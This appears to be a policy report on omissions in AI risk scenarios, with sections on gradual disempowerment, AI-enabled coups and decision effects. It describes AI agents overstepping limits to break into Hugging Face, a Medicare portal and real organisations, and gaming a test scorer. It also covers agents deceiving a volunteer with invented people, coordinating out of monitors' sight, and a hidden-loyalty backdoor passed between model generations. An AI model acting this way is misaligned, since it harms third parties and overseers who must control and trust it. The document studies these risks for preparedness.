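A good objection is that ordinary people would have AI too. If it reliably did what they wanted, they could use it to understand a tax bill, notice that they were losing influence, and organise against that loss. But good advice doesn't remove competition. An honest AI adviser could tell a shopkeeper that replacing her staff would weaken workers everywhere, but she might still go bankrupt if she alone kept them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI would help people act together as well as see the problem.

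There are also some historical reasons for doubt. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power in many democracies. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although rulers in some other oil states have used the revenue to avoid answering to taxpayers. Votes can evidently protect people whose work the state doesn't need, at least where institutions are already strong. But pensioners live in countries that still need younger workers, so they are an imperfect test of what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

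The usual definitions of loss of control don't fit gradual disempowerment well. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that even two widely negotiated definitions differ. Under the EU Code, people may still be able to recover control, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain it. Gradual disempowerment might be irreversible even if every model still obeyed its owner, so it probably wouldn't count as the loss-of-control risk that the Code requires providers to assess.

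Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature" and their method. They placed 12 concrete scenarios on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). A process with no clear beginning and no agreed measure of damage is hard to place on either scale. Foresight writers have more freedom, and the Centre for Future Generations made human agency one of the subjects of its AI scenarios.

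### How a small group could seize power

People who plan a coup today need many others to help them, and any of those people can refuse or talk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- AI workers could replace officials and soldiers and obey one leader, whatever the law says.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to act.
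- A few people could have sole access to the AI systems that are best at hacking, military planning or weapons design.

For example, the head of an AI company might have two trusted engineers give a model a hidden loyalty to him. The model helps to train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Two generations later, the army buys the newest version to control its drones. Army inspectors test the model for ordinary faults and find none. When the company head attempts a coup, the drones surround parliament and ignore their officers' orders.

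A president could act more openly, replacing one unit after another with systems that take orders only from his office and presenting each change as a way to save money. By the time anyone objected, few soldiers might be left who could refuse to help him.

Take-Off already contains many of the conditions necessary for a coup. The American partnership that controls the best systems directs millions of AI workers. Close allies get limited access months later, and the public gets it later still. In the scenario, the danger comes from an AI system with hidden goals. If the system instead obeyed a handful of officials, they would be well placed to stage a coup.

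Existing categories could easily miss this version. The AI would do what its operators intended, so it would seem secure on that part of the British security axis, although the coup would presumably count as malicious use. The coup wouldn't count as loss of control if somebody were in control throughout. Anthropic's discussion of insiders is mainly about people who might steal a model, but a chief executive could order engineers to alter one without stealing anything.

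People plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would be asking it to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power. This risk might deter a well-informed plotter, but an overconfident one could still try, and the attempt could end in either a dictatorship or an AI takeover. The risk is therefore a better reason to study coups and loss of control together than to leave coups out.

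Competition is probably a stronger objection. If several companies and governments have similar systems, the plotters lose their advantage. Open-weight models are already close behind closed ones, but the Government Office for Science says even a three-month lead still matters in a race between developers, and the gap in Take-Off is wider. Access to a good model also wouldn't help a general much if he had lost control of his drones. A coup would therefore be much more plausible if one organisation were far ahead and armed forces had already automated a lot of their work.

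### Cases that no single organisation can test

Anthropic covers harm inside a developer in detail, but public planners mostly don't. In Take-Off, a leaked memo suggests that the leading system tried to copy itself to an outside server, and few people take the warning seriously. The story leaves out the practical questions a government would face, such as whether the company has to tell anyone, who can inspect its computers, and what happens if the model has already reached a cloud provider in another country. A response plan that takes effect only when a model goes on sale would be too late for this case.

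Failures among agents with different owners are harder for any one company to foresee. Suppose a supermarket's purchasing agent reads a false report of a rice shortage and doubles its orders. Other supermarkets' agents see the price rise and do the same. A haulage company's agent moves its lorries to the best-paying routes, and a bank's fraud agent blocks the unusual payments. Some towns run out of food, although every agent has followed its instructions and would have passed its developer's tests.

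Stix and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the access it needs, and checking for failures that could spread between connected AI and other systems before deploying an agent in an important setting. The supermarket could limit the size of an order, for example. But it can't inspect the bank's agent or its competitors' agents, so somebody would have to test all of them together. A regulator could do this, though it would need to decide whether food, transport or banking officials were in charge.

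The last case combines AI failure with another emergency. If the UK's flood scenario, with its weeks of power cuts, happened in the world of Augmented Growth, where many workers depend entirely on AI, a hospital might have to move patients, find generators and plan staff shifts without its usual planning software, relying on staff who have never done this planning by hand.

This combination looks negligible if planners treat the two events as independent. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of happening within five years and lasts two weeks. If both happen at random times over those 260 weeks, they overlap only if they start within two weeks of each other, which has a probability of roughly 4/260. The chance of an overlap is then

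0.1 × 0.1 × 4/260 ≈ 0.00015

or about 0.015%, far below the 0.2% limit of the register's lowest band. But floods and power cuts can cause AI failures. If the flood had a 40% chance of disabling the hospital's AI, the probability of the combination would be

0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

or 4%, which is two bands higher. These numbers are invented, but they show why scoring each hazard separately can hide a combination that deserves a plan. AI could also fail in a crisis without any physical damage. Stix and colleagues expect that some malfunctions would still happen even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals.

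### What a wider catalogue adds

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a useful check on a list of six cases. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' 2024 paper on the repository sorts 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 23 narrower subjects. About 65% of the risks arise after a model's release and only about 10% before it, so the wider literature also rarely covers harm inside a developer.

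The repository also points to two smaller gaps. The first is the welfare and rights of AI systems, which the British futures mention only in Take-Off, where some people argue for AI rights because they believe the machines are conscious. The second is environmental damage. The OECD team discusses energy and water mainly as limits on AI progress, and one of its examples is a data centre project in Chile that stopped temporarily because of concerns about its water use. A different scenario would be one where the technology works well but cities and farmers compete with data centres for water.

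Unequal performance across languages is another case left out. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* notes that AI reasons much less well in languages with little training data. But none of its four main trajectories covers what might happen to a country whose language still has little training data while its neighbours automate their schools and clinics.

A catalogue can't show that a list is complete, because it contains only what people have already written about. It also names subjects without describing how the harm would come about. "Concentration of power" could mean a monopoly on chips, a corrupt president or a hidden loyalty in a model, and each would need a different plan. Still, an author who had gone through the repository would be unlikely to overlook environmental damage.

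### Missing good outcomes

The reports can also leave out benign cases. The British set has no scenario in which extremely capable AI remains secure, and none in which frontier AI is both widely available and secure. In Open Frontier, it is widely available but not secure. Yet the Government Office for Science gives evidence that open-weight models have both risks and benefits for security. Criminals can remove their safeguards more easily, but independent researchers can also test them more thoroughly and study how they work.

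Defences do fairly well in two of the five futures. In Slow Burn, AI finds and fixes flaws in software, and defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Augmented Growth, defensive AI stops most large-scale threats. The office could have gone further and described a world where AI had rewritten most old software by 2030, and ransomware gangs were giving up because even small clinics were hard to attack. Strict limits on open-weight models might then do more harm than good.

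Without such futures, officials can easily tell whether a policy is too weak but will rarely discover that it is too strict. Leaving them out is easier to justify in registers and company frameworks, which are meant to prepare for harm. A foresight report is also supposed to help with opportunities.

### Why cases drop out

Some reasons for leaving a case out are on the record, while others are guesses from outside:

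| Reason | What is documented | What outsiders must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the brief | The OECD trajectories concern capability, and Anthropic leaves several social harms to other teams | Why the sponsors set those limits |
| Low plausibility | British officials set aside "wildcards" in 2023 as unlikely by 2030 | Whether they considered a coup and rejected it |
| Hard to measure | Stix and colleagues left out disempowerment as uncertain, and OpenAI tracks only measurable risks | Whether governments left out disempowerment for the same reason |
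| No department responsible | Every risk in the UK's national assessment has a department that must plan for it | Whether the lack of an obvious owner has kept a risk out |
| Awkward for the sponsor | Nothing | The whole explanation |
| Dangerous to publish | Anthropic redacted an appendix for public safety | Whether the appendix contains a missing case |
| Kept in a classified or internal version | Some sensitive risks are missing from the public UK register, and the science department has its own unpublished AI scenarios | Whether those include the missing cases |

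A report's brief is the best-documented reason for its omissions. It accounts for every omission in the table's OECD column and for most of the slow social harm that Anthropic leaves out. It only partly explains the omissions from the British set. The Government Office for Science included social effects in its stories without giving them an axis of their own, and it could have included a coup in the same way.

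The gap on agents with different owners plausibly exists because no single department is responsible for them. In the supermarket example, the food, transport, business and finance ministries would each have part of the problem. But divided responsibility may delay an entry rather than prevent it, since the register already has an entry on digital resilience failure, which also cuts across many industries and which somebody had to take charge of.

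Awkwardness could matter most in the decision to leave out coups. A civil servant who proposed a scenario in which a prime minister used AI to stay in office would need approval from people who work for that prime minister. An AI company would have to publish a scenario in which its own chief executive seized power. Awkwardness may not explain the British omission, though, because a coup by a British minister would also break the rule against new UK government action. The Government Office for Science was also willing to publish a future in which an American partnership holds "extreme power", which must have been somewhat uncomfortable for a close ally of the United States.

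The need for secrecy is a good reason to withhold the details of a case, such as which military systems a plotter would need to control, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that officials have considered it. A minister could say whether the science department's register includes an AI-enabled coup without describing the scenario, as Dan Jarvis did for loss of control.

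## Did the published scenarios anticipate the incidents of 2026?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into computers at several organisations that nobody had meant them to access. Most of these agents were taking safety tests at the time. Earlier reports had often described an AI system exceeding its instructions inside an AI company, but hardly any had described such an incident starting in a safety test.

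### A fair comparison

The scores below show whether a document published before an incident described four elements of it: who or what acted, where, by what steps, and on what scale. "Described" means that a planner could have prepared for that element from the text, and "partly" means that the text came close to this. This test is fairer than counting every omission as a failure, since a scenario set isn't a forecast. It is also fairer than giving credit for a general statement that AI could enable cyberattacks, which would fit almost any incident.

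The Government Office for Science published its five futures in June 2026, too late to anticipate incidents that began in April. The UK's 2026 risk register came out on 14 July, just after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 is the fairer comparison. The scores cover only public documents, and the British science department's unpublished loss-of-control scenarios may have come closer to what happened.

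### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, and the third for Redwood Research.

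The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI says the agents were mainly looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer but believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so those agents gained nothing from the attack.

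The earlier documents score as follows:

| Document | Actor | Setting | Path | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Partly | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| UK *Chronic Risks Analysis*, July 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic's Risk Report, February 2026 | Described | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Described | Partly | Partly | Partly |
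| British futures, June 2026 | Partly | Partly | Absent | Absent |

OpenAI had listed hacking as a capability to track and "Undermining Safeguards" as a subject for research. These categories cover much of the behaviour in the incidents, but not the sequence of events. Two of Anthropic's eight sabotage pathways, escape and rogue deployment, are closer to what happened, but Anthropic concentrated on models with persistent dangerous goals, whereas the agents in July were trying to pass a test. In the British set, Take-Off mentions an attempted escape and Open Frontier mentions failures among groups of agents, but both do so only briefly.

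METR came closest to anticipating the incidents. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to finish it. That is a good description of the agents' motive two months later, but the summary doesn't describe hundreds of agents with different tasks working together against another company.

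METR also thought that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. The July incident was a weak test of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 27 June staff traced odd network activity to a hacking test in which agents were passing each other messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage, the company repaired the affected system on 5 and 6 July, and agents were communicating again by the 8th. OpenAI shut the models down later that month, once it understood what they were doing, but until then the agents hadn't faced the kind of investigation METR had in mind.

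### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

The models had instructions to attack a fictional target in a simulation that was meant to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, the simulation did have access, and the models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

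Anthropic's February report partly anticipated the actor, since the company allowed for a model that makes an innocent mistake when a lot is at stake. The report did not include the setting, a contractor's test system, or the path, in which a model does roughly what its testers asked while mistaken about where it is. The damage was far below anything on Anthropic's list, which covers only contributions to catastrophe.

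Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for most of what happened, but in four runs Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, which looks more like the overreach METR described. The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

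### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

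OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving misaligned agents.

METR had described this kind of actor in May, and had partly described the path, since the agent met an obstacle and overstepped its limits to get round it. The setting also partly matches, because the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, but METR's warning was about engineering work at AI companies, and this agent was reading about health budgets. Nothing in the earlier documents matches the scale of the incident, a small intrusion that no one in the Australian government noticed for almost three months.

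OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and told the Australians on 10 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Australians might never have found out if OpenAI had not told them. Take-Off does not discuss disclosure.

### The British institute's own test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found harmful behaviour in its own work. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

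AISI admits that it didn't anticipate the extent and severity of the behaviour. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't expected them to target real people. AISI helped to produce the British futures and publishes the International AI Safety Report, so its staff were among the best-informed people in any government.

AISI had also had some warning. OpenAI had announced its models' part in the Hugging Face attack four days before the behaviour at AISI began, and Anthropic had stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. But four days was little time to rethink a test programme, and OpenAI's announcement was about agents escaping from isolation, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

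For each incident, the table gives the best score that any one of the earlier scenario documents earns:

| Incident | Actor | Setting | Path | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Described | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's tests | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Medicare portal | Described | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| AISI's test | Described | Absent | Partly | Absent |

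These scores are judgements, and a stricter reader could lower several of them. The poor results for setting are harder to excuse than those for scale, which are poor because developers wrote their lists to cover catastrophes and all four incidents were much smaller.

### Was testing a recognised place for harm?

Engineers knew that a test could go wrong. OpenAI isolated its test systems partly to stop unauthorised network activity, and METR's examples of overreach included agents breaking out of isolated systems. But METR used these examples as evidence of what agents might do inside companies, and the developers' published frameworks mainly treated tests as a way to detect danger.

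The people running the tests seem to have made the same assumption. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. Anthropic admits that a test range containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

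Capability tests are also unusually likely to provoke this behaviour. To measure the most a model can do, testers remove its safeguards, set very hard problems and let it work for a long time. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The developers' safety frameworks depend on knowing what their models can do, so the developers were running them in the most dangerous configuration.

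AISI now thinks that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from people who misuse public models. If a developer had included this view in a 2025 risk report, the setting column would look quite different.

### How much could anyone have known?

These incidents look more predictable now than they did in June. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack "an absolutely wild incident". She works at METR, whose earlier report did best in the comparison above.

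The rarity of the behaviour also made it hard to find. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. Someone who read 100 of those records at random would have had a probability of about

100 × 6/141,006 ≈ 0.4%

of seeing even one of the break-ins. AISI's rate was far higher, at 10 runs in 122, but AISI had deliberately opened the internet to its agents and warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

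OpenAI has less of an excuse, because it had seen signs of this problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the messages meant. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

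By May 2026, a report could have described a scenario in which an agent under test can't solve its task, so it attacks somebody else's computers to get the answer. METR had already published the main elements of this scenario. It would be unreasonable to expect a report from early 2026 to include 700 cooperating agents and an imaginary rule about scoring.

### Was progress faster than the central case?

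On some kinds of work, it was. In the OECD's continued-progress trajectory, where the length of software tasks doubles every seven months, AI would have handled tasks of 274 minutes, or about four and a half hours, by mid-2026. Three more doublings give

274 × 2³ = 2,192 minutes

which is a working week of about 37 hours, in early 2028. Yet METR reported in spring 2026 that agents were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was cheap to verify.

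The OECD figure is the length of task that AI completes at least half the time across a standard set, whereas METR's figure is for work that suits AI especially well. METR found agents much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The central case may therefore still be about right for an average task.

But METR lists finding security flaws among the easily checked kinds of work, and the agents used that ability against Hugging Face. An official who planned for an average pace of progress would have prepared too late for this danger. The OECD's variants do allow for such uneven progress.

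Experts' forecasts have had a similar problem. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI specialists and skilled general forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert it surveys is substantially underestimating AI progress. Benchmarks measure ability, so this doesn't show that they also underestimated the risk of an incident.

The British futures have a different timing problem, because AI that works against its operators appears mainly in Take-Off, near the end of the decade. The agents of 2026 caused trouble even though they were far less capable than the system in Take-Off and investigators found no secret plan. Steady progress with poor security, a combination missing from the British set, therefore looks more plausible than it did in June.

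METR anticipated the pace better. In May it predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for this but doesn't prove it, because the agents were in runs that OpenAI itself had started.

### What changed afterwards

Most revisions up to December 2026 changed procedures. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, whereas in June the on-call staff let the run continue.

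AISI will make testers justify internet access each time, watch tests as they run and check that the tasks are solvable. Anthropic promised to check contractors more closely and to monitor its test records continuously. It also accepted that it must change how it models such threats. In its August risk report, it raised its rating of misalignment risk, partly because of the cybersecurity incidents.

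OpenAI made the clearest change to a scenario when it advised organisations, in its technical report, to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The UK's new register entries on AI-related cyberattacks, published a week before OpenAI disclosed its role, still describe attacks directed by a malicious person. The government's October work on incidents involving AI agents may eventually change that.

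In Australia, the Medicare case led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's argument for AI safety legislation in 2027. Ministers are also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Documents released in November suggest that officials need a better way to handle warnings. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

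## How does a choice of scenarios change a decision?

After the incidents of 2026, developers and officials mostly revised their procedures but kept the same scenarios. That matters only if different scenarios would lead someone to a different choice. A small invented example shows how they could.

A health ministry has to decide how quickly hospitals should let AI agents handle bookings, prescriptions and supplies. Under fast adoption, every hospital connects the agents within a year. Under guarded adoption, hospitals also keep trained staff and manual procedures as a backup, which is expensive. The ministry considers three futures. In the slow future, AI improves little. In the secure future, it improves and does what hospitals want. In the insecure future, it improves just as much, but criminals and malfunctions keep shutting the systems down.

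The ministry's planners estimate what each policy would cost in each scenario, in billions of pounds. If they don't want to assign probabilities to the scenarios, they can compare the policies by regret. A policy's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest policy in that scenario.

| | Slow | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of fast adoption | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of guarded adoption | 4 | 4 | 8 |
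| Regret of fast adoption | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Regret of guarded adoption | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A cautious planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If the set contains only the slow and secure futures, that policy is fast adoption, whose largest regret is 0, compared with 3 for guarded adoption. If the set also includes the insecure future, the planner picks guarded adoption, because its largest regret is still 3 while that of fast adoption rises to 12. The decision changes even though the planner has not revised any estimate or learned anything about how likely the insecure future is.

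This rule ignores probability, so the insecure future would reverse the choice even if its chance were one in a million. Anyone using the rule therefore needs a sensible cut-off for plausibility, and whoever sets it has a lot of control over the answer.

Planners who are willing to use probabilities can compare expected costs instead. Let *q* be the probability of the insecure future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The two policies then cost the same when

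1.5(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 4(1 − *q*) + 8*q*

which gives *q* = 2.5/14.5, or about 17%. Above that, guarded adoption is cheaper on average. A planner who leaves the insecure future out has in effect set *q* to zero, probably without meaning to.

The 17% threshold depends on the estimated damage. If fast adoption did 12 in damage in the insecure future instead of 20, it would rise to about 38%. Guarded adoption would still be the better choice under the regret rule, but only by 3 to 4.

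Adding scenarios doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the planners add a fourth future in which fast adoption costs 3 and guarded adoption costs 5. The largest regrets stay at 12 and 3, so the decision doesn't change. If fast adoption were cheaper in every future, the ministry would make the same choice with twenty futures as with two. It is more useful to look for a scenario in which the favoured policy does badly. The British health department removed one possible example, a future with frequent cyberattacks on infrastructure.

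### Do people notice missing scenarios?

Officials could partly correct for an incomplete list of scenarios by allowing for cases that are not on it, but experiments from the 1970s suggest they would not allow enough for them.

The experiments used fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to evaluate a tree for a car that fails to start. Their later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), describes the design. One group of students saw six named branches, including the battery, fuel system and ignition, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

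The students who saw the full tree put about 8 failures in 100 under "other". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. To allow for those causes, the students who saw it should have put about 47 under "other", but they put only about 16 there. They assigned the remaining 31 or so to the three branches they could see, which got about 84 failures instead of 53.

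The instructions had warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. A similar warning in a government report may not help much either.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail. So if a report lists only three of six ways that AI could disrupt a hospital, readers may overestimate the risk from those three and still underestimate the total danger.

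Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Mechanics presumably know that ignition systems fail, but when the diagram left this out, they either didn't think of it or didn't put it under "other".

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes left out of a fault tree. People may not think of the missing causes, may be unsure what belongs under "other", or may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is part of the problem, an official report could mislead readers more than an anonymous diagram, because they have more reason to assume that experts checked the list.

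The result may not apply directly to AI policy. The students spent a short time on a problem that didn't affect them, whereas civil servants may work on a plan for months and show it to critics. On the other hand, a car has a limited number of parts, and mechanics see starting failures every week. Nobody has comparable experience of AI disasters, so officials have fewer memories to fill the gaps with.

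### The way planners divide the futures

The number of scenarios a report gives to each topic can affect readers' judgement even when the report leaves nothing out. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one.

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that people start by dividing probability evenly among the listed possibilities, then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, the resulting bias toward even probabilities was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

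The British set has five futures, and AI progress continues in two of them. An official who starts by giving each future a 20% chance therefore gives continued progress a 40% chance. If the Government Office for Science had merged those two, leaving four equally likely futures, the same official would have started at 25%.

How the planners divide the futures could decide the hospital example. If they give three futures equal probability, the insecure one gets 33%, well above the 17% threshold, so the ministry chooses guarded adoption. If they instead split the slow and secure futures into five versions in total, with the same average costs, the insecure future becomes one of six and its probability falls to 16.7%. Fast adoption then has an expected cost of 4.58, against 4.67 for guarded adoption, so the ministry switches back to fast adoption even though nobody has learned anything new about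 AI.

### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, but people often judge as if it did. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a test of professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the same break in relations would follow. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%.

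Adding a cause to a scenario can't make it more likely, but it makes the outcome easier to picture. Given the scenarios "a hospital network goes down for a week" and "a gang uses a stolen model to break into a hospital network, which goes down for a week", a minister may feel that the second is more probable and be more willing to spend money on it.

Imagining an event can change behaviour too. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, visitors asked some American householders to imagine themselves using cable television and gave others ordinary information about it. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, against about 20% of the second. The effect may be weaker in a government department, where budgets, committees and rivals slow decisions, than it was for a cheap consumer purchase.

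Dramatic dangers also get more attention outside the laboratory. Slovic and colleagues describe two American newspapers that published about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Readers' estimates of deaths from each cause closely followed the amount of coverage. But the researchers caution that the influence could run either way, since editors may print what readers already worry about.

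Detail doesn't always have a large effect. When Fischhoff and colleagues made the branches of their fault trees more detailed without adding or removing any, people's estimates changed only slightly. A scenario that is hard to picture may even seem less likely after someone tries to picture it. Steven Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine having a disease, and those given vague, unfamiliar symptoms then thought they were less likely to catch it. Gradual disempowerment has no single dramatic event to picture, so describing it may persuade readers less than describing an escaped AI agent.

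Judgements of plausibility are also unreliable because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. In the experiments that Slovic and colleagues summarise, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right number, but the number fell outside them 20–50% of the time instead of 2%. Seven well-known engineers made the same mistake when they predicted how high an embankment could be before its foundation gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of being right, and all seven ranges were wrong. Experts who are asked where a reasonable worst case ends will therefore probably give an answer that is too mild.

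### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The best-documented case of scenarios affecting national preparations is the UK's planning before Covid-19. In *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She identified overreliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, as one of the main flaws.

The national assessments did contain a second scenario for infectious disease, but officials made it far smaller:

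| Year | Assumed deaths from pandemic influenza | Assumed deaths from another emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario had 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for the other disease. Covid-19, which later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, fit neither scenario because it was not influenza and killed far more people than the other scenario assumed.

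The Department of Health based the smaller scenario entirely on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, although its expert committee had said that a new disease of this kind was likely and warned that nobody could yet estimate its impact. According to research cited by Slovic and colleagues, residents of flood plains make much the same mistake when they treat the most recent flood as the worst they need to worry about.

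#### How the scenarios affected the plans

The two scenarios were also based on different assumptions about what the government could do. In the influenza scenario, officials left out the effect of any countermeasures, because these would depend on the virus. Planners therefore concentrated on coping with mass illness and death. In the smaller scenario, basic contact tracing stopped the outbreak after about 2,000 casualties.

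Planners considered contact tracing for a small outbreak but not for a pandemic. Hallett found that they hadn't properly considered the technology, skills and infrastructure needed to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

Officials had a reasonable defence. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything. The system was supposed to build general capabilities that officials could adapt quickly. She also said her team lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios.

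Experts across the Western world had ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. She accepts that both existing scenarios belonged in the assessment, but objects that they shouldn't have excluded a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, which was foreseeable after SARS and MERS (both coronavirus diseases).

#### Would another scenario have helped?

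The choice of scenario probably affected the UK's response to Covid-19, but the Inquiry can't show how much. It heard 68 witnesses and obtained a large number of internal documents, which is far better evidence than exists for most scenario exercises. However, nobody can test how 2020 would have gone with a coronavirus scenario in the assessment. Hallett also blames confusing institutions, poor leadership and public services already close to capacity, and those problems would have remained.

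Officials kept the SARS scenario on the list for years without necessarily preparing for it. Between 2008 and 2019, the national assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for that plan, it received only interim plans from individual health agencies, so Hallett isn't satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed.

Hallett recommended moving away from single worst-case scenarios. In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning shouldn't depend on one scenario and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to develop several. But it still considered a challenging, plausible worst case the right benchmark for general emergency capabilities. In July 2025, the government said that later that year it would begin reviewing how to give additional scenarios more prominence.

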